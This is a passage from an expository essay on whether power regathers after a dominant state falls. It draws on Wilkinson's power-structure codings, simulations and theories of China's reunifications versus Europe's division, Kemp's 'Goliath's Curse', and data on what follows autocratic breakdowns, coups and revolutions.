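The third loss of Ming dominance ended differently, with another state taking the Ming's place. The Manchus had built an expanding state in the north-east by 1625. Famine, banditry and bankruptcy then weakened the Ming from within, and the Manchus took Beijing in 1644. Ming princes held out in the south for years, but Wilkinson counts the Manchu state as the only great power by 1650. At the level of the whole system, the succession took no more than fifty years.

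The collapse of the Mongol Yuan dynasty, one of the most complete in the narrative, is not among the thirteen. The Yuan governed an empire in 1350, but from 1355 it fell apart into regions under warlords. One warlord's rebel state became the Ming, which drove the Mongols out of north China in 1368 and 1369 and dominated the system at the next coding, in 1375. Because the empire broke up and the new centre formed between two of Wilkinson's dates, the codes go directly from empire to unipolarity. A count of falls based on 25-year snapshots therefore leaves out the fastest successions.

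### Did losing a centre make a new one more likely?

The East Asian series is long enough to test the weak version of the claim, that new centres form more often than usual after a fall. Across the whole series, the system had a dominant state 49% of the time, which would give between six and seven cases out of 13. Fifty years after the system was first coded as having no dominant state, it had one in 5 of 13 cases (38%). After one hundred years, it had one in 8 of 13 (62%). Whether falls seem to favour new centres therefore depends on how long after the fall one looks, and both results differ from the average by only one or two cases.

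A comparison with equally divided systems gives a stronger result. East Asia was bipolar at 14 dates. At seven of them it had just lost a dominant state, and in five of those cases one state dominated again 25 years later. At the other seven, when no state had recently been dominant, one state dominated 25 years later in only one case. Bipolarity seems to have been much less stable when one state had recently been dominant.

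This has two possible explanations. A recent centre may leave behind something that makes dominance easier to rebuild, such as an administration, an army, or neighbours used to paying tribute. Or dominance may simply have been easier to achieve in some epochs. Between 275 BC and AD 150, and again between 1275 and 1850, one state dominated in 36 of 42 codings. All five quick returns from bipolarity occurred in these two epochs.

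This second reading is partly circular, because such epochs can be identified only in hindsight, and a slow return of dominance would have ended them. Thirteen falls are too few to decide between the two readings, but the second has the advantage of also explaining the rest of the series. Outside the two epochs, one state dominated in only 21 of 74 codings, and the three longest gaps all occur there.

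### India and the ancient Near East

The same kind of series exists for India from 500 BC to AD 1800. Wilkinson and Tsirel's *Analysis of Power-Structure Fluctuations in the “Longue Durée” of the South Asian World System* found an unusual tendency towards bipolarity and unipolarity in this series, with unipolarity the most common structure. The Guptas, for example, became the single dominant power in northern India around 350, but revolts and a revived rival, the Vakatakas, had ended their dominance by the mid-fifth century.

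Wilkinson and Tsirel describe the Indian series as a first-order Markov process, in which the chances of each next state depend only on the present state. The East Asian codings can illustrate the idea. One state dominated 25 years after a bipolar date in 6 of 14 cases (43%), after a tripolar date in 4 of 11 (36%), and after a multipolar date in 3 of 32 (9%). If the process were strictly Markov, the chance of a dominant state 25 years after a bipolar date would be 43% regardless of what had come before. The comparison of the 14 bipolar dates suggests that East Asia probably does not fit this description, because it mattered whether the system had recently had a centre.

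Wilkinson and Tsirel found that in India, how long a power structure had lasted did not affect how likely it was to change. Some structures were less stable than others, and all changes seemed to run to, from or through bipolarity and unipolarity. These rules held for more than two thousand years. If so, a multipolar India usually came to have one or two great powers, which supports the idea that dispersed power gathers again. But unipolarity gave way just as regularly. Wilkinson and Tsirel found no progress towards greater centralisation over the whole period, and the sequence of structures would show much the same pattern if read backwards. Both findings count against a general pull towards concentration, which ought to have left clearer signs.

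They also reported possible cycles of 300 to 400 years, and shorter ones of one to three generations, which they offered for historians to examine. Regular cycles would mean that older history matters, which is hard to reconcile with the Markov result. The Markov result seems safer, because 2,300 years leave room for only six or seven repetitions of the longer cycle.

Wilkinson coded the power structure of the Near Eastern system at ten-year intervals from 1500 to 700 BC and found it mostly multipolar or unipolar. Egypt, the Hittites and Assyria each seemed close at times to taking over the whole system, but none did. The system never became nonpolar either. Wilkinson compared the series with several theories and found that the classical European model of the balance of power matched the sequence of structures but not how the changes came about. On this evidence, Waltz may be right that dominance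 gives way to several great powers but wrong about why. A leading state can lose its position through a disputed succession, a revolt or an invasion from outside, even if no alliance has formed against it.

### Collapses that rivals compete for

The number of great powers is a poor guide to what happens to the territory a fallen centre leaves behind. Graefrath argues that great powers compete for such territory when they fear that an adversary could take it and shift the balance of power, which he says depends on material resources and geography. He tested this argument on the collapse of the German, Japanese and British empires from the 1940s onward, and then on every power vacuum that appeared between 1945 and 1989.

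The German case fits well. Nazi Germany had controlled most of Europe, and both the United States and the Soviet Union had reason to fear what the other could do with its industry and population. Within about four years, by 1949, the continent was partitioned, and each led one half. Graefrath also explains why great powers sometimes send armies to rule a territory directly and sometimes only give a local ally money and weapons. The choice depends on how vital the interest is and on whether the national government has collapsed along with the foreign one. Germany itself had no national government left in 1945, and the victors ruled their zones directly.

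The collapse of the Yuan offers an older example than any of Graefrath's of a territory that a great power left alone. As Wilkinson recounts, the Ming sent expeditions into Mongolia in 1369, 1372 and 1374, and in 1381 they conquered Yunnan, where Mongol forces were making a last stand. Tibet had regained its autonomy from the Yuan by 1350. It turned inward, had little military or political weight, and remained independent until the eighteenth century. The Ming had good reason to fear that the Mongols would regroup in Mongolia or Yunnan, but nothing comparable to fear in Tibet. So even when a new centre quickly replaces an old one, it may not take over everything the old one held.

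One weakness in Graefrath's argument is that fear is hard to measure separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A historian who knows that the Ming invaded Mongolia will easily find evidence that they feared it. His survey helps because it covers every power vacuum in a fixed period, including those nobody wanted.

Fear of a rival's gains should be strongest where there are only three great powers. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) illustrates why with three states that have nine, six and three points of power. If one is destroyed, the two survivors divide its power, and the stronger takes the larger share.

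| State that falls | Points of the two survivors | Share of the stronger survivor |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest (9) | 12 and 6 | 67% |
| The middle one (6) | 13 and 5 | 72% |
| The weakest (3) | 11 and 7 | 61% |

The leading state starts with a 50% share, and whichever state falls, the largest share afterwards is higher. Motin concludes that when one of three great powers begins to collapse, the other two will race to seize as much of it as possible, because neither can risk letting the other take it all.

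In each of his three cases, a single state came to dominate the system in less than twenty years. The first is the successor kingdoms of Alexander's empire. After a child inherited the throne of Egypt in 204 BC, the kings of Macedon and of the Seleucid Empire both attacked Egyptian possessions. Neither kept the lead, because Rome came in from outside and had defeated both by 189 BC. The second is China's Three Kingdoms. Wei conquered the weak kingdom of Shu in 263, while Wu tried and failed to take some of Shu's land. Wei's successor state, Jin, conquered Wu in 280. The third is the last decades of China's Northern and Southern Dynasties. The southern state of Chen took territory from a declining Northern Qi in the 570s, Northern Zhou conquered the rest in 577, and the Sui, who had replaced Northern Zhou, conquered Chen in 589.

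This is the clearest support for the claim in the record of state systems, but it rests on only three cases, two of them from China. The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, whose argument Motin discusses, reasoned that if three great powers are equally strong, the third will always protect the victim of an attack, so none of them disappears. Motin replies that any agreement between two of them leaves the third without a possible ally. His cases cannot settle that dispute, because in each one the great powers were clearly unequal from the start.

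### How far the codings can be trusted

Nearly all of the long series rest on the judgement of one man, Wilkinson. He acknowledges in *The Power Configurations of the Central Civilization/World System in the Eighth Century* (2022) that some of his decisions are close. He grants, for example, that the system in AD 700 could be called unipolar because the Arab Caliphate held so many large cities and rich provinces. He codes it as tripolar because the Caliphate was facing revolts, and because Byzantium was still fighting for Armenia while paying tribute to Bulgaria, which suggested respect for Bulgarian power. Another historian could reasonably leave Bulgaria out.

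Such decisions can change what appears to follow a collapse. Wilkinson codes East Asia as unipolar in 225, 250 and 275. Motin treats the same period, the age of the Three Kingdoms, as one of the few clear cases of tripolarity in history. In Wilkinson's coding, one state was dominant again 75 years after the Han were last coded as dominant, but the gap would be 150 years if Motin is right.

The sources for early periods are also biased. The fullest records of the ancient Near East come from boastful conquerors. When a state leaves no records for a short time, Wilkinson assumes it had turned to internal affairs, and when the gap is long, he usually treats it as a collapse. This rule is sensible, but some of the falls and recoveries he identifies may only be gaps in the archives.

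The interval between codings matters even more. If one keeps only every fourth East Asian code, or one per century, the number of falls drops from thirteen to four. Dominance then appears to take 200, 300, 700 and 700 years to return, which would suggest that new centres form very slowly. Wilkinson first coded East Asia at intervals of 100 years, later at 50 and then at 25. At ten-year intervals, the collapse of the Yuan would probably appear too, and dominance would typically seem to return even faster.

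Where a system ends is also open to dispute. Burma left the East Asian system in the 1820s, when it went to war with Britain, and much of Southeast Asia followed. By 1850, the last date coded, the Taiping Rebellion had begun to weaken the Manchu state. Wilkinson nevertheless codes the system as hegemonic, since the smaller region that remained still deferred to the Manchus. Their position rose from unipolarity to hegemony partly because the system had shrunk. The series stops there because European powers had absorbed East Asia into a larger system, so the record of thirteen returns after thirteen falls leaves out the fall of the Manchu dynasty in 1912.

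Other datasets provide less of a check than their number suggests. Kopalyan, as Motin notes, built on Wilkinson's work, though he defined great powers more broadly and took political influence and ideas into account. Kaufman and colleagues also tested their conclusions on a database covering most of known international history, but they name Wilkinson among the scholars whose work they extend. Even if all three studies find that balance is not the normal condition, they are not independent, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than three separate findings would be.

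Wilkinson's published series cover only five systems: East Asia, India, Egypt, Mesopotamia and the Central system that formed when Egypt and Mesopotamia merged around 1500 BC. Chase-Dunn, Hall and Manning, in *Rise and Fall*, state that large polities rose and fell in every world system with at least the political organisation of a chiefdom, which gives some support for generalising. They also ask whether distant systems rose and fell at the same time. If they did, Mann's objection that civilisations in contact are not separate cases would apply here too. In Motin's dating, the last separate systems merged in 1860, and every leading state that has fallen since then fell within a single global system.

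## Why was China reunited repeatedly while Europe was not after Rome?

In Wilkinson's East Asian series, one state always became dominant again after a fall, though it sometimes took centuries. No state did so in Europe after Rome. This comparison is the main test of the strong claim that a new centre nearly always forms. If Europe stayed divided by luck, the claim could still hold, with Europe as an exception. If lasting conditions kept Europe divided, we should expect new centres only where those conditions are absent.

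### The two sequences

Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, list four long periods in which China was divided.

| Period | Dates | Years | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warring States | 475–221 BC | 254 | Qin |
| Six Dynasties | AD 220–589 | 369 | Sui |
| Five Dynasties and Ten Kingdoms | 907–960 | 53 | Song |
| Southern Song | 1127–1279 | 152 | The Mongol Yuan |

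Each period of division in China ended in a succession, in that the state that reunited the country had not ruled all of it before. The dates of these periods simplify what happened. Jin had already reunited China in 280, but it lost the north within forty years. The Song dynasty began in 960 and took almost twenty more years to conquer the last of the other kingdoms.

China was also divided for longer than the list suggests. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite a count in which China was unified for 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BC and 1911, or 54%. The three listed periods after 221 BC cover only 574 of the other 990 years. Much of the rest presumably falls in centuries when one dynasty ruled most but not all of the country.

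Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, observe that no empire after Rome united a large part of Europe for more than a few decades. Charlemagne became emperor in 800, and his grandsons divided his lands into three kingdoms in 843. The Habsburg Charles V, Holy Roman Emperor from 1519 to 1556, owed his many kingdoms to generations of marriages. He ruled them separately and divided them between his son and his brother when he abdicated. Napoleon was at his strongest around 1810, and his enemies defeated him for good in 1815. Hitler controlled most of the continent in 1942 and had lost it by 1945. No other state took over everything that any of these rulers had held.

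In *Escape from Rome*, Scheidel measures dominance by the share of a region's people who live under its largest state. In farming societies this is a better guide than land area because rulers depended on taxpayers and recruits. By this measure Rome was far ahead of every later European state. Scheidel describes Europe after Rome's fall as several states of broadly similar strength.

Scheidel also uses counterfactuals. He takes later occasions when an empire might have formed and asks how much of history would have to change for it to succeed. Charles V, for example, was fighting the Ottomans in the Mediterranean, France in Italy and Protestant princes in Germany. Without the Ottomans, he would still have had to defeat the other two. A bid that needed several such changes probably did not fail by accident. The method relies on the historian's judgement of what else would have stayed the same,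 so economists have tried to simulate the process instead.

### Mountains and farmland

Jared Diamond argued in 1997 that high mountains, dense forests and an indented coastline kept Europe divided. Critics replied that China is more mountainous. About a third of China south of the Great Wall lies above 1,000 metres, compared with around 6% of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues argue that the position of the mountains matters more than their extent. Europe's ranges separate Italy and Spain from France, while China's highest ground lies in the south and west, away from the large northern plain.

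To test this, they divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. Their simulation starts in 1000 BC with every hexagon as an independent state and runs to 1500 in steps of five years. Neighbouring hexagons fight more often if their land can produce more grain, and the winner takes the disputed hexagon. A state's chance of winning is

p = own resources / (both sides' resources × (1 + d))

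where d measures how much rough ground, heat or cold hinders conquest. On flat ground with a mild climate, d is zero and this is Tullock's contest formula with a decisiveness of one. The richer side therefore wins more often than it loses, and since each victory adds territory, it tends to grow. On very rough ground d is 2. Two equal states each win one war in six there, and the other two-thirds of their wars change nothing.

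In the simulation, wars across the sea are much rarer than wars on land, and a state can use only a third of the resources it holds overseas. Border hexagons can also secede, especially in difficult terrain and from states with long frontiers.

The economists ran the simulation 30 times and calculated a Herfindahl index of territory. On the scale used for markets, China's index passed 5,000 around AD 500, equivalent to one state holding roughly 70% of the land, and approached 10,000 by 1500. Western Europe's index was still about 2,000 in 1500. They then removed possible causes from the simulation.

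| What they removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | China unites and Europe stays divided |
| Heat and cold as obstacles | China unites first, and Europe is more united by 1500 than before |
| All obstacles, including the sea | China unites first, and Europe follows a few centuries later |
| Differences in farmland | Almost the same as when they removed nothing |
| All obstacles and all differences in farmland | China and Europe unite at a similar pace |

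They conclude that either terrain or the location of good farmland is enough to produce a united China and a divided Europe. The results support terrain more strongly. When all farmland is equally productive, Europe remains divided to the end. When only farmland differs, European unity is delayed by a few centuries, which is much less of a problem for the strong claim than permanent division. The run without obstacles removes secession as well as terrain, because the chance that a border region breaks away is proportional to d, which is zero in that run. Large states are therefore much more likely to keep growing.

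All these runs begin with complete fragmentation, so they show how a first centre forms. To study what follows a collapse, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues added random crises that could break up a state, and started the simulation from the map of AD 250, when Rome still dominated Europe but China had split into three kingdoms. The simulated Roman Empire never returned after it collapsed, while in China a new phase of consolidation followed every collapse. They also ran the simulation starting with China in seven pieces and an empire the size of Charlemagne's in Europe, and China still always ended up more concentrated than Europe.

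If Europe tends towards several middle-sized states, Rome needs explaining. The simulation did not produce a Roman Empire when the economists made Mediterranean farmland more productive or gave Rome a military advantage, each on its own. When they made both changes, larger Mediterranean empires appeared but did not regularly extend beyond the Alps. On this reading, Rome's fall and China's reunifications each returned the region to its usual condition, so both outcomes could have happened without any general tendency for power to gather after a collapse.

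The simulation has weaknesses. It originally predicted several large states in sub-Saharan Africa, where, according to the economists, no large agrarian state outside Ethiopia lasted long before 1500. It also predicted empires in Argentina and the eastern United States, although the most advanced states in the Americas before European contact were in Mesoamerica and the Andes. The economists corrected these errors by adding, among other things, tropical disease and the slow spread of maize. The corrections are plausible, but the economists made them after seeing the errors. The simulation also produces nothing like the Mongol Empire. It leaves out alliances because strategic behaviour would have made it too complex to run, but the economists expect that alliances would have kept Europe even more divided.

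Their definition of Europe also matters. It covers only the land west of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste, which leaves out Constantinople, where the eastern half of the Roman Empire survived until 1453.

### The threat from the steppe

Ko and colleagues attribute the difference to the threats each region faced. China faced one severe, recurring threat from steppe nomads to its north, while Europe faced smaller threats from Scandinavia, Central Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. In their formal model, a severe threat from one direction encourages unity because small states cannot cover their costs. Threats from several directions favour separate defences and make a single empire less likely to survive.

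An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose China consists of three regions that can each raise 40 units of revenue, and holding the northern frontier costs 60. The northern region cannot afford this alone, and if it falls, the invaders can attack the others. Together the three can raise 120, twice what they need. Now suppose three European regions can also raise 40 each, but each faces a different invader, who costs 30 to stop. Each region can pay for its own defence, and an emperor with one capital would be far from at least two of the frontiers.

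Steppe armies reached much further into China than into western Europe. Guangzhou, the southernmost major Chinese city, is almost as close to the steppe as Vienna, on western Europe's eastern edge. Of seven major waves of nomadic invasion since the first century AD, six reached China and two reached Europe. Ko and colleagues also used Chinese data over time to test whether nomadic attacks made unification more likely. Each additional attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher long-run probability of unification. China suffered 2.5 attacks per decade on average, so if the effect is additive, the steppe threat raised that probability by about 16 to 21 points.

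The association between nomad attacks and Chinese unity could also run the other way, if a rich, united China attracted more raids. Ko and colleagues argue that weather drove many of the attacks, because cold and drought killed the nomads' herds and forced them to look for food elsewhere. That makes reverse causation less likely. But the same bad weather could ruin Chinese harvests and weaken a dynasty directly, so weather does not completely isolate the effect of the attacks.

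Nomads gave China a reason to unite, but they also divided it. The Jurchen, a people from the north-east, conquered the northern half of Song China in 1127, which began the last of the four long divisions. The Mongols ended it by conquering both halves. Ko and colleagues accept that invasions caused chaos at first, but say that the pressure towards unity worked over the long run.

The steppe explanation and the terrain explanation often predict the same thing. All ten dynasties that ruled most or all of China began north of the Yangtze, and nearly all kept their capitals in the north. Either the need to guard the northern frontier or the location of China's largest plain in the north could explain this pattern. In a simulation by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, China united even without the steppe, and adding it only made unification slightly faster. This suggests that the steppe threat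 was not necessary. However, the simulation did not include the defence costs on which the steppe argument depends, and Koyama and Sng worked on both the simulation and the steppe study, so the two are not independent.

The steppe threat faded after Russia's expansion into Central Asia in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries took away the nomads' refuge, but China remained united under the Qing dynasty until 1911. This rough test shows that Chinese unity could continue for generations without the threat. It doesn't refute the steppe explanation, because a state can outlast the conditions that created it.

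### Strategy and reform

Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, rejects the idea that Europe was bound to stay divided or China to unite. She compares Europe from 1495 to 1815 with the Chinese states from 656 to 221 BC. For more than three centuries the two looked alike. An alliance led by Qi stopped Chu in 656 BC. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 BC but was itself conquered by a neighbour in 473 BC. Wei and then Qi became the strongest state, but both suffered decisive defeats.

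Hui attributes the difference to how rulers raised armies and money. From 356 BC, Qin introduced universal conscription, gave land to all registered men and taxed what they produced. It replaced nobles with officials chosen for merit, who governed down to the household. Hui calls such measures self-strengthening reforms. The French kings and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous cost and sold public offices. She calls these "self-weakening expedients", because they paid for the next campaign but left the state poorer and less able to control its own forces.

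Qin started wars far more often after its reforms. In the three centuries before 356 BC, it started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers. Between then and 221 BC, it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of the 51. Alliances responded to its attacks only eight times, partly because its six main rivals were busy fighting one another. Qin also used bribery and deceit to divide them. In 247 BC, an alliance under a general from Wei defeated Qin's army. Qin then paid officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

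Hui thinks that the outcome in China may have been undecided until that moment. If so, a more trusting king might have kept China divided for much longer, and Scheidel's method would require only that small change to the historical record.

Napoleon's France came closest to repeating Qin's success. The Revolution had replaced the old expedients for raising men and money with conscription and national taxation. But these changes came so suddenly that they alarmed every other power, whereas Qin's had looked like improvements on what its neighbours were already doing. Napoleon also depended on allies who could desert him. They supplied about half of the 600,000 men he sent against Russia in 1812. Qin raised an army of the same size from its own people to invade Chu, even though France alone may have had more inhabitants than all the Warring States together.

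Hui disputes the geographical explanation, pointing out that the lands Qin conquered also contained mountain ranges and great rivers, which had helped independent states to form there. The simulation weakens this objection, because the position of barriers mattered more in it than their number. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues add that Qin's rivals carried out similar reforms. Hui replies that Qin's were more thorough, and that by the time Qin was clearly the main threat, defeats had left most of its rivals too weak to catch up.

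The larger difficulty is that Hui's comparison ends with the first unification. Strategy may explain why Qin won, but it less obviously explains why Sui, Song and Yuan later succeeded in different circumstances. A lasting condition such as terrain explains repetition more easily. Hui does offer a lasting condition, which is Qin's legacy. After the Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, the Han quickly restored the empire with the help of Qin's centralised administration, a model that later dynasties could also copy.

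Because of this legacy, each reunification of China made the next easier, so the reunifications are not independent evidence for any theory. Rome also left behind laws, roads and a tradition of imperial office, but nobody managed to rebuild its western empire. An inherited administration therefore seems insufficient to restore a large empire without something else, such as favourable terrain or a common enemy.

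### Fewer states and stronger rulers

Europe looks less like an exception if we count its states, because their number rose for at least seven centuries after Rome but later fell. Ko and colleagues report 37 states in 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. His figure for 1500 is much higher than theirs for 1300 largely because he counted small units generously. The Holy Roman Empire alone may have contained as many as 1,000 states, depending on how one defines a state.

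Europe consolidated greatly, from 500 units to 25, but did not gain a single centre. If the 25 states had been equal, Europe's Herfindahl index would have been only 400 out of a possible 10,000. Still, for people in most of the 475 units that disappeared, power had gathered in a larger and more distant capital.

Tilly argued that war both reduced the number of European states and made the survivors grow. To raise armies, rulers had to find men, money and supplies, and in doing so they built tax offices and bureaucracies. As in Mann's account, Europe's division helped to concentrate power within each state. In China, the same kind of competition went further, and Qin's new administration helped it absorb its rivals completely. Conquest was harder in Europe because, as Hui notes, most states had weak administrations, which Napoleon found difficult to take over and run.

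### Hierarchies that collapse and form again

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, defends a more general claim that power gathers again after a collapse. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) surveys more than 300 states over some 5,000 years. He uses "Goliath" for a society in which an elite dominates everyone else by controlling such things as violence, information and resources. In his view, Goliaths are fragile and eventually collapse, but new ones usually replace them.

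He gives three conditions for their rise, set out in *The Cost of Greatness*, a review of the book (Kilian, 2025). The first is lootable resources. Grain is easy to find, store and seize, so a ruler can live off farmers more easily than off hunter-gatherers. The second is that a small group can monopolise the best weapons, as it could with bronze swords but not with wooden spears. The third is that people have nowhere to go. Farmers on the Nile, for example, had desert on both sides.

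Together these conditions explain why domination returns after a collapse, since the fields, weapons and desert remain when the ruler has gone. Kemp adds a cultural cause: people in Goliaths learn to admire dominance, and ambitious warriors, priests and officials then try to recover their predecessors' power. He estimates that states have lasted 326 years on average, and empires of more than a million square kilometres only 155.

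The three conditions existed in both China and post-Roman Europe, so they can't explain why only China regained an empire. We can use them, like Olson's theory of bandits, to predict that somebody will dominate the farmers, but not how large a territory the winner will rule. Kemp's evidence therefore supports the claim that power reconsolidates within small territories, which is much weaker than the claim that a continental centre returns.

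His third condition may still help explain how Europe's division affected its people. Kilian recalls Edward Gibbon's remark that a Roman in trouble with the authorities found it very hard to escape. In a divided Europe, some dissidents, merchants and craftsmen could cross a border. Rulers still dominated their own subjects, but those who could leave had more bargaining power than they would have had under a single empire.

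Kemp expects domination to be less likely to return where wealth is more equal, resources are harder to loot and people can leave. He expects the same where people reject the old hierarchy or remember more inclusive ways of governing. He suggests that a deep enough collapse could create such conditions and give democracy a chance. This makes his argument easier to test, because a collapse that left wealth, weapons and people's ability to leave unchanged should produce a new hierarchy sooner than one that changed them.

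Kilian calls Kemp's arguments heavily documented and generally persuasive, but values the book more for its change of perspective than for absolute accuracy. In his Peace Magazine review, *Goliath’s Curse* (2026), Stephen Riggins objects that Kemp exaggerates the influence of inequality and neglects the cultural achievements that give life meaning. Riggins also questions whether one theory can explain both sudden and slow collapses. The difference matters for any claim about new centres, because a successor may develop during a slow decline, while a sudden fall can leave nobody ready to take over.

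Kemp extends his argument to the present by treating data as a new lootable resource, which intelligence agencies and technology companies collect on a vast scale. Riggins finds this part of the book the weakest. He argues that past collapses may be a poor guide to the future, and that Kemp contradicts himself by calling the modern world an intensification of the past while warning that the next collapse could be permanent.

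## Who holds power after a dictatorship or an old elite falls?

Political scientists who study power within states have many more falls to examine than historians of empires, who have only a handful, because rulers lose office somewhere almost every year. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people, and recorded what followed when each one ended.

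Geddes and her colleagues define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group the leaders come from and who influences policy, so a regime can outlast its ruler. When Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle and the regime continued. When protesters drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, clerics set up a new autocracy with different rules. After Zine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in 2011, some of his former supporters helped to bring in democracy. Geddes and her colleagues count a country as democratic only if its elections are reasonably fair and competitive and the winner is allowed to take office.

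The same group stayed in control after about 55% of leadership changes in autocracies. The other 45% ended the regime, and more than half of those led to a new autocracy run by a different group. Democracy followed at most 22% of all leadership changes.

The 55 cases count as successions if the centre is the ruler, but not as falls if the centre is the ruling group. Among the remaining 45, succession was slightly more common than dispersal, so the strong claim that a new centre nearly always forms does not hold within states. Democracy disperses power only in a limited sense, because the country still has one government and one army, but the chance of controlling them is spread more widely.

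Autocracy lasted much longer than any one group of autocrats. Geddes and colleagues found that the median regime lasted 14 years, while the median unbroken period of autocracy lasted 23 or 28 years, depending on the measure. The difference was largest where the army or a single strongman ruled. Those regimes typically lasted eight years, and one followed another without a democracy in between.

These figures cover what came directly after a regime fell, and some of the democracies were short-lived. Tunisia's lasted about ten years, until President Kais Saied suspended parliament in July 2021. The following year he introduced a constitution that gave him most of the power. A researcher would therefore have classified Tunisia as a case of dispersal in 2014 but as a succession in 2022.

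### The way a regime ends

Democracy followed nearly three-quarters of the autocracies that ended when they lost an election or insiders changed the rules, compared with fewer than one in five of those brought down by a coup, uprising, insurgency or foreign invasion. Only military dictatorships gave way to democracy more often than to another autocracy. Regimes built around one man gave way to democracy least often.

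The fates of fallen dictators may explain part of this pattern. Geddes and colleagues compared what happened to rulers who lost office when their regimes ended.

| Fate of the fallen ruler | New autocracy followed (%) | Democracy followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 14 | 6 |
| Prison | 22 | 11 |
| Exile | 38 | 23 |
| None of these | 27 | 60 |

A new autocrat has good reason to get rid of a predecessor who might return, which makes restoration less likely. A dictator who expects prison or death has little reason to negotiate and is more likely to hold on until someone removes him by force. The people with the weapons to do that are then well placed to rule. Military rulers have more reason to negotiate, because officers can hand over the government and go back to barracks with their careers intact.

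Poor countries with weak institutions may be more likely both to have violent transitions and to end up with new dictators, so the comparison does not prove that force prevents democracy. Geddes and her colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for such differences.

Democracy became a much more common result of a dictatorship's fall after the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union no longer had the same reasons to keep friendly dictators in power. Of the 16 communist countries in 1988, five had ceased to exist within a few years, including the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. The break-ups produced 22 new states in the data. Twelve became democracies at once, though two did not last long, and nine became autocracies, of which three later democratised. Foreign governments and organisations still controlled the remaining one in 2010. The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia were partitioned,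 and power within the new states was sometimes dispersed and sometimes held by a new dictatorship.

### Military coups

Coups are a narrower test, because the officers who carry them out already command an organised force. From 1950 to 1989, 56% of successful coups against dictatorships began a new autocracy, and 14% led to democracy within two years. Most of the rest replaced only the leader. From 1990 to 2015, half of such coups began a new autocracy, but the share that led to democracy within two years rose to 40%. Foreign pressure is one likely reason, since donors increasingly threatened to suspend aid unless the new rulers held elections. Large public protests after a coup also seem to push the new rulers towards democracy.

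Power in Niger dispersed three times in half a century and gathered again each time. Officers set up new dictatorships in 1974 and 1996, the second time by overthrowing a democracy that had begun in 1993. In 1999 and 2010, they overthrew autocrats and then allowed competitive elections. Mamadou Tandja, who won the presidency after the 1999 coup, later dissolved the National Assembly and extended his term, which led to the 2010 coup. The democracy that followed ended with another coup in 2023.

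Political scientists disagree about whether coups cause any of these democracies. Some compare years just after a coup with other years under the same regime, and find no reliable link with democracy after 1989. That method leaves out sixteen short-lived autocracies that had no other years to compare, because a coup was recent throughout their existence. Half of the sixteen became democracies. Other researchers compare years within the same country, which lets them include nearly all of the sixteen, and they find a link.

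Neither method is clearly better. The comparison within countries mixes military regimes with others, and military regimes both have more coups and democratise more often for other reasons. In four of the eight short-lived autocracies that became democracies, as in Thailand after 1991 and 2006, the coup had overthrown a democracy, so it would be odd to credit it with restoring one. The disagreement doesn't affect the finding that coups against dictators make a new dictatorship more likely.

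Measures of how autocratic a country is can miss a change in who rules it. Two years after the 227 successful coups examined in Predictive Heuristics' *Good coup, bad coup* (2015), 41% of countries were still in the same broad category on a scale from autocracy to full democracy. Their rulers may nonetheless have changed completely. When General Idi Amin overthrew Milton Obote in Uganda in 1971, an army faction with a different ethnic base replaced a civilian party, but the country's score hardly changed.

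### Why revolutions often strengthen the state

A revolution can leave the state more powerful than the old ruler was. Alexis de Tocqueville made this argument about France in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856). The monarchy had already sent officials called intendants to run the provinces, but nobles, guilds, regional courts and the Church had privileges that limited what they could do. The revolutionaries abolished those privileges. The prefects Napoleon appointed to govern the departments in 1800 did much the same work as the intendants but met far less resistance.

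The American sociologist Theda Skocpol extended the argument to Russia and China in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979). In her account, each old state was struggling against stronger foreign rivals, and landowners resisted the reforms or taxes it needed to compete. Peasant revolts then broke the landowners' hold on the countryside. The new leaders had to raise armies against domestic enemies and foreign powers, and no landed class was left to stop them. The Bolsheviks founded the Red Army in early 1918, and it had about five million men by the end of 1920. The French, Russian and Chinese revolutions each ended with a more centralised and bureaucratic state.

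Barbara Geddes re-examined Skocpol's book in her work on case selection and found that foreign threats did not predict revolutions well in Latin America. This weakens Skocpol's explanation of why revolutions begin more than her account of what they leave behind, although three successful revolutions cannot show how often a revolution has this result.

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way studied a wider set of cases in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022). They found that autocracies born of violent social revolution, such as those in the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam and Cuba, last unusually long. They argue that revolutionaries attack powerful groups at home and often alarm foreign governments, and that these enemies fight back. If the new regime survives, the war leaves it with a united leadership, a loyal army, and none of the churches, landowners or rival parties around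 which an opposition could have formed.

A revolutionary government may not survive if it starts too large a fight. The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia provoked a war with Vietnam and lost power in 1979, after less than four years. Avoiding a serious fight may also make power easier to take again. Bolivia's revolutionaries took power in 1952 but compromised with their opponents and rebuilt the army, and General René Barrientos overthrew them in 1964. Geddes and colleagues count three separate autocracies in Bolivia over the next fifteen years.

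Most dictators do not fall to social revolutions. Their successors usually take over a state where the old army and landowners remain. These new rulers face the same threats as the people they removed.

### Do the same families return?

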